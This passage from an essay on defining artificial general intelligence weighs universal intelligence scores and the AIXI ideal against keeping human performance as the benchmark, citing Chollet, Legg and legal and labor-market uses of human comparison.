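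Researchers can estimate the score by testing agents on a sample of simple environments. But the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, since one that needs only a short program in one language may need a longer one in another. The choice of language could therefore change which of two agents ranks higher.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe a theoretical agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score on the measure. AIXI is incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it. They use the measure mainly to support the idea that intelligence extends far beyond the human level, and don't say which score would count as AGI. If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, they suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. People would then still decide which tasks count, though their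 performance would no longer be the standard.

### The case for keeping human level

People are the only example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts, so they are a useful check on any other measure. If a new scale ranked a pocket calculator above a person, we would conclude that the scale was wrong. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes François Chollet, who expects to recognize AGI when it becomes "outright impossible" to create tests that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His criterion also uses people as the reference, and it doesn't require anyone to list the relevant abilities in advance.

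Legg, one of the inventors of universal intelligence, still uses the human standard. He helps run the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg said in September that it was too early to declare AGI.

Labor markets and laws are also built around people. An employer choosing between an AI and an applicant has to compare the two. Courts often judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars will want to know whether they are safer than human drivers. A universal intelligence score wouldn't help with any of these decisions, which is a reason to keep comparing AI with people. But each decision concerns one kind of work or conduct, so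 they don't justify waiting for a single date when AI matches people at everything.
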